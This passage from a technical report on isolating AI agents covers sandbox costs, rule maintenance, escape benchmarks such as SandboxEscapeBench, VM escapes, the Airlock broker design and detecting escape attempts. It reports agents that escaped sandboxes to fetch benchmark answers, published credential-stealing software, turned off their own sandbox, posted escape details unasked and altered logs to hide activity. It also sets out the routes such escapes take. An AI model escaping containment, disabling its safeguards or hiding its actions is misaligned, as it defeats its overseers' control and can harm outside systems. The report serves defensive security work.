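Warm sandboxes also use resources while idle. *TideSand* found that agents use the processor in short bursts but keep memory occupied in between. If the bug-fixing agent has four warm containers, all four hold memory while the model generates its next response, including the plugin's container, which handles only 5 of the 200 calls.

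A reasonable compromise is to keep the sandbox for editing and searching warm and run tests from an untrusted project in fresh copies. The developer could also replace the warm sandbox after the agent runs untrusted code. Either way, the agent slows down only when contamination is most likely, but the program that runs the agent has to detect those cases.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

Sandboxes start automatically, but people usually have to write and update their rules. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A new plugin may need access to another web address, and a new test suite may need access to another folder.

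OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a single policy shared by a large group of its own staff. The policy lists the folders Codex can write to and the destinations it can and can't contact, and it requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. With per-plugin isolation, each plugin needs its own version of these lists.

In Cursor, a company administrator's list of permitted websites replaces the built-in list instead of adding to it. An administrator who enters only the company's own server could therefore cut developers off from package sites they could reach before. Adding the sites back is easy once someone finds the cause, but each developer may first lose time on what looks like an ordinary network fault.

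For a small team, the time needed to maintain the rules is a much stronger reason to limit the number of compartments than the time needed to start them. Suppose an agent has 12 plugins, each updated monthly, and checking one plugin's rules after an update takes 15 minutes. The checks would take 36 hours a year. Starting 12 containers at 0.4 seconds each takes under 5 seconds per session, or 80 minutes a year for 1,000 sessions.

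Maintenance also tends to loosen rules, because somebody adds a missing permission when a task fails, but a permission the plugin no longer needs causes no failure and usually stays. The developer can counter this by logging which permissions each tool uses and regularly removing the rest, though this may remove a rarely used permission that a later task needs.

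## How the boundaries hold against an agent that is trying to get out

Most of the attackers discussed so far had to plan ahead. An agent that is trying to escape can adapt as it goes, because it chooses all 200 of its calls. It may be able to use what it learns from a shell command in call 30 to misuse the web fetcher in call 150.

The evaluations of IsolateGPT, AgentBound and Sandlock did not cover agents that try to escape. Other researchers have since tested such agents, mostly against containers and virtual machines.

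### Agents that left a sandbox to finish a task

CoSAI compares an AI agent to an insider threat, the security term for someone who already has access to a company's systems and might misuse it. The comparison is about access and skill, not intent. In CoSAI's view, an agent crosses a boundary because it is in the way of the agent's goal, and because developers build agents to be persistent.

CoSAI's examples mostly fit this description. In August 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped an evaluation sandbox to fetch a benchmark's answers instead of solving the task. Claude Mythos 5 was working on a cybersecurity challenge when it published a credential-stealing software package, which ran on 15 outside systems within an hour. When Claude Code's sandbox blocked an action, the agent switched the sandbox off and carried on. Nobody had told these agents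 to leave their boundaries or attack a real system.

The failures were in different layers. The package got out through a network connection that the agent should not have had, while Claude Code was able to change its own sandbox settings. CoSAI's lesson for both is that something outside the agent's reach has to enforce the isolation.

In one of CoSAI's cases, a simulated user did ask the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to escape its container and send a message during a test. The model reached the internet from a system that was supposed to connect to only a few services, and the researcher found out when it emailed him. It then posted details of its escape on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic says the model did not reach its own weights or any internal system, so this was not a full escape from containment.

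One hopeful sign is that, in the test of nine frontier models described earlier, the newer generations tried more of the standard attacks but did not find the gap that some other models found. CoSAI thinks safety training may be discouraging this kind of discovery. Operators can't count on that, because training differs between providers and anyone with an open-weight model can remove the effect with further training.

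### SandboxEscapeBench

The largest published test of deliberate escape is SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. In each of its 18 tasks, the model works in a container that the researchers have deliberately weakened. The container sits inside an intact virtual machine, so a successful escape does no harm.

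Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software or settings that run a single container, and six are in the Linux kernel. All correspond to documented problems. The model gets a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container. It is told that it is in a container and must get out, but not what the weakness is. It succeeds if it reads a secret string from a file in the VM.

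In AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional with experience of container escapes would need. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take under half an hour, and the hardest one to two hours. Each model tried each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

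| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
| :- | :- |
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

The average success rates don't show how steeply performance fell as the tasks got harder. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on the easiest tasks, succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and never succeeded at levels 4 and 5.

Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an agent or an attacker could afford plenty of them. If every attempt at a level 3 task had the same 40% chance, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time. (Real tasks are less uniform. A model may solve one every time and another never.)

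GPT-5.2 did worse at escaping than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suspect a change in training. Refusals may explain part of the difference. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before its tokens ran out, and in almost half of all its attempts it wrote something resembling a refusal, often citing a lack of authorization. Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A low score can therefore reflect refusal rather than inability to escape, and a prompt injection that convincingly claims authorization might get past that refusal.

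When the researchers told the models what the weakness was, Claude Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled, but GPT-5's changed little once it had a reasonable number of tokens. Agents that share what they find, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could help each other in the same way.

Within two months of publication, the researchers tested four newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, including those no earlier model had solved. It failed 14 times, a success rate of about 84% if it made the same 90 attempts as the earlier models.

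The larger budget explains some of this, but not all. Success rose steadily with the number of tokens in the first round, yet Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same larger budget and each failed at least 30 times. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the following April, so the benchmark went from half solved to fully solved in under five months. GPT-6.2 Astra, which later broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network, is probably even stronger.

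### What a planted weakness shows

An operator can't read these percentages as the chance that an agent will escape from an ordinary container. That chance has two parts:

P(escape) = P(the container has a usable weakness) × P(the agent finds and uses it)

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a known weakness, so the benchmark measures only how often an agent exploits one. If 5% of a company's containers had such a weakness, an agent that exploits half of these weaknesses would escape from 2.5% of the containers, one that exploits 84% would escape from 4.2%, and a perfect one from 5%. Once agents can exploit most known weaknesses, the risk depends mostly on how many containers have one, which the company can control.

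AISI reports that every successful breakout in the first round used an already disclosed weakness. Patching and careful configuration would have prevented them. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence that agents can escape a container that is up to date and properly configured, but it does show that the operator now has very little room for mistakes.

Even specialists designing an escape test can leave gaps, though. While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had taken four escape routes nobody had planned, some of them through weaknesses in the VM around the container. The team then replaced default login details and removed kernel features that the tasks didn't need, both sensible steps for any operator.

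The researchers' advice seems to have become stricter as the results came in. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* quotes their paper as saying that correctly configured, up-to-date containers remained appropriate for the models of the time. The updated paper's conclusion recommends treating "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. It also cites NCSC guidance that hypervisor isolation should be the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

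### Virtual machines, hypervisor size and patching

A virtual machine (VM) is not enough to safely contain a sufficiently skilled agent. Dinaburg (2026), of the security company Trail of Bits, instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary VM, and reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that it did so three times. Before the third escape, he had installed every available update and rebuilt the VM software from its newest source code.

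His first recommendation is a smaller hypervisor, which gives the agent less code to search for flaws. With one of these, the agent froze the host computer but did not get out. This is still a failure if other people's work is running on the host, but it is much better than an escape.

He also recommends patching quickly. Automatic updates are not enough, because his machine ran an older Linux release that had not received some fixes. In some cases the developers had fixed a bug without recognizing that it affected security, so nobody had marked the fix as urgent. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a similar delay in sandbox products. The makers of the isolation software generally had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but the products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a new version. An operator therefore has to check which version is running.

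CoSAI suggests terms that a customer can hold a supplier to. A supplier can't promise flawless software, but it can promise that no part of the isolation has a known, exploitable flaw. It can also measure how long its patches take and name a substitute protection wherever a patch is delayed.

Dinaburg adds logging and time limits. The bug-fixing agent's 200 model calls take about 15 minutes, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber kept working for roughly 12 hours. A one-hour limit would leave plenty of time to fix the bug but prevent a 12-hour search, provided that the next session doesn't inherit the agent's notes.

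Edera, which sells a sandbox that gives each workload its own small VM, reports a much better result. It tested 14 of SandboxEscapeBench's 18 scenarios on a live system and assessed the other four from the design. It found that its product blocked 16 and limited the damage in another. The remaining escape succeeded because the operator had shared the host's files with the VM. Edera argues that containers fail because they share a kernel, not because people configure them badly, but bad configuration caused the one full escape from its own product.

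Edera then gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside one of its VMs, documentation of the design, and answers to any questions it asked. The model tried for days and did not escape. Edera attributes this to the hypervisor, not to a lack of ability in the model. One failed attempt can't establish that, especially since Claude Opus 4.6 was well behind Mythos Preview on SandboxEscapeBench. Dinaburg used a different hypervisor and a later model trained for cybersecurity, so the two tests don't show how much of the difference in outcome was due to the boundary.

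A capable agent may also try to learn about its surroundings before attacking. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposal for a hypervisor to hold extremely dangerous models, warns that a rogue AI may examine the hypervisor or the hardware underneath. Anthropic says that in the first version of Cowork, Claude did not know it was in a sandbox. This might avoid prompting the agent to think about escape, but it would be a poor defense against an agent that examines its environment.

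### Green's assessment

In his September 2026 post, Green describes his role as refereeing other people's arguments about whether sandboxing is enough. He thinks the incidents at OpenAI may be only the tip of the iceberg, since outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. He also points to similar incidents at Anthropic, and to OpenAI research showing that models can pass on prompt injections that copy themselves. (He knows of no case of that outside a test.)

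According to Green, OpenAI's sandboxed agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April and had found one by late May. OpenAI did not act until the package service crashed in early July.

The boundary held for weeks, and after it failed the agents had more than a month before anybody responded. A better sandbox would have held for longer, but the slow response had more to do with OpenAI's staff, who had a warning and did not follow it up. A company that takes five weeks to react to a breach needs a far stronger boundary than one that reacts in an hour, because the agent gets many more attempts.

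### One strong boundary or a broker for every call

The argument for a single boundary is strongest when the agent is trying to get out. In Anthropic's first version of Cowork, nothing outside the VM could make an exception, so an agent could not get out by persuading someone to grant one. Claude Code does allow exceptions, and the case in which it turned off its own sandbox shows that the risk is real.

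Exceptions to a boundary become more dangerous as an agent makes more requests. If a broker refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests and each decision is independent, an agent that makes 200 such requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Stopping the session after a few refusals would greatly reduce that chance.

Dinaburg's test exposed a weakness of the single boundary: an agent that gets through it can reach whatever the host can. Nested layers can reduce the dependence on one boundary if they don't share a kernel or a proxy.

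*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program that enforces rules on an agent is only as strong as its separation from that agent. An agent that takes over the program can ignore the rules and alter the logs. Sandlock's supervisor, for example, runs on the same kernel as the commands it supervises, so one kernel flaw could compromise both.

Their design puts the agent in one VM and the program that checks its requests in another. The processor and a small layer of trusted firmware keep the two VMs apart, and also keep the host's operating system from reading either. A request goes through these steps:

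1. The agent tries to open a file or contact a website.
2. The agent's VM has no network card or disk that it can use independently, so the request goes to the second VM.
3. The second VM compares the request with the user's rules and records it.
4. If the rules allow the request, the second VM carries it out and adds any credential it needs. The credential never enters the agent's VM.

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has escaped its inner sandbox and controls its VM's kernel. The checks should still apply because they run outside that VM. Even if the agent found a network route that bypassed the second VM, it would not have the user's credentials.

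This combines a large boundary with a separate check on each request. But once the bug-fixing agent controls its VM's kernel, it can forge requests, so the second VM can no longer distinguish the shell's requests from the tracker plugin's. The second VM can still enforce rules for the agent as a whole, but different rules for each tool would require a separate VM for each tool.

Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The design can't filter allowed actions by purpose, so an agent that is allowed to comment on the public tracker could still post private code there. It also doesn't close every hidden channel, such as the timing of events. The second VM has to read whatever the agent sends, so a flaw in that VM's software would be dangerous.

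In a prototype on a small development board, file access and short network messages slowed by less than 15%. The agent's speed in sending large amounts of data fell by 51–70%, which would matter for big downloads but not for most of the 200 calls. The prototype runs ordinary agents without changes, but it needs a feature of Arm processors, and AMD and Intel versions would require those companies' cooperation. The evaluation tested function and speed but not security, so the case for its security rests on the design.

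No published test appears to put the same agent against both a whole-agent boundary and a per-call design. The closest is AgentEscapeBench, which has a model write a program to break out of a given sandbox, then runs the program in a fresh VM to see whether it works. It covers process sandboxes, containers, gVisor, Firecracker and a full VM (*Sandbox Families*). Most of these have a deliberately open version, to check that the test works, and a version with default settings.

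The test would allow a fair comparison of isolation technologies, and unlike SandboxEscapeBench it includes sandboxes with no planted weakness. Its documentation doesn't give results. The test compares how strong the boundaries are, not how much they enclose. Because the attack is a single program, the test would not cover an agent that combined several permitted tools or persuaded a broker to grant an exception.

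*SandboxBench* comes closer to testing the second kind of harm. Of its 15 challenges, three involve sending data past network filters, four involve finding planted credentials, and eight involve escape. But all of them use containers, so it doesn't compare granularities either.

Without such a test, the comparison depends on published arguments. These support keeping the power to make exceptions away from anything the agent can influence, which is easier with one boundary than with a decision on every call. They give less support to relying on that boundary alone. Smaller compartments still limit which credentials and files an agent has when it starts looking for a way out, although they can't stop it from combining the tools it is allowed to use.

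### Crashes and other signs of an attempt

An operator doesn't have to stop every escape attempt if failed attempts are noticeable. The longer SandboxEscapeBench runs suggest that many are, because agents often crashed their own sandboxes while attacking them.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failed attempts in which the sandbox crashed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
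| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Some crashes affected only the container, while others froze the whole VM around it. Half of the crashes came within the first 11% of the attempt, early enough for an alarm to be useful. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure for the agent, reasoning that in real use it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. This is plausible, but they ran no monitoring, so they did not measure how often anyone would notice.

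A successful escape may not set off a crash alarm. If Mythos Preview made 90 attempts, about 76 ended in an escape and 14 in a crash, so stopping the agent at the first crash would have helped in fewer than one attempt in six. The alarm should help more often with a well-maintained container, because an agent that can't find an easy weakness has to try more and riskier things.

Ordinary work also crashes sandboxes. A test suite that needs more memory than its container allows will fail suddenly, and nobody should treat that as an attack, so the operator needs to know what the agent was running just before the crash.

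Per-call sandboxing could make these signs easier to miss. If every command gets a new sandbox, a crash ends only that command, and the next one starts normally. The developer may never notice, and the agent gets another try. The program that runs the agent should count crashes and stop the agent after a few. A crash is easier to notice when a VM holds the whole agent, because the session stops. In Dinaburg's test, his main job was to restart the computer whenever the agent froze it.

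Detecting less obvious signs of an escape attempt depends on records. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits in which some agents had switched off monitoring or altered logs to hide what they had done. Storing the log where the agent can't write to it helps, but the operator still has to trust whoever runs the storage. CoSAI recommends also making changes to the log detectable. Each entry can include a code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone alters an old entry, the next entry's code no longer matches. The operator can also publish checkpoints elsewhere and compare the log against them.

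Airlock sends its records to an outside ledger that accepts only additions. If an agent takes over the VM that does the checking, the operator can't trust anything recorded afterwards, but can still detect any change to the earlier entries. Those entries should include the agent's first blocked requests, which are most likely to reveal an escape attempt before it succeeds.
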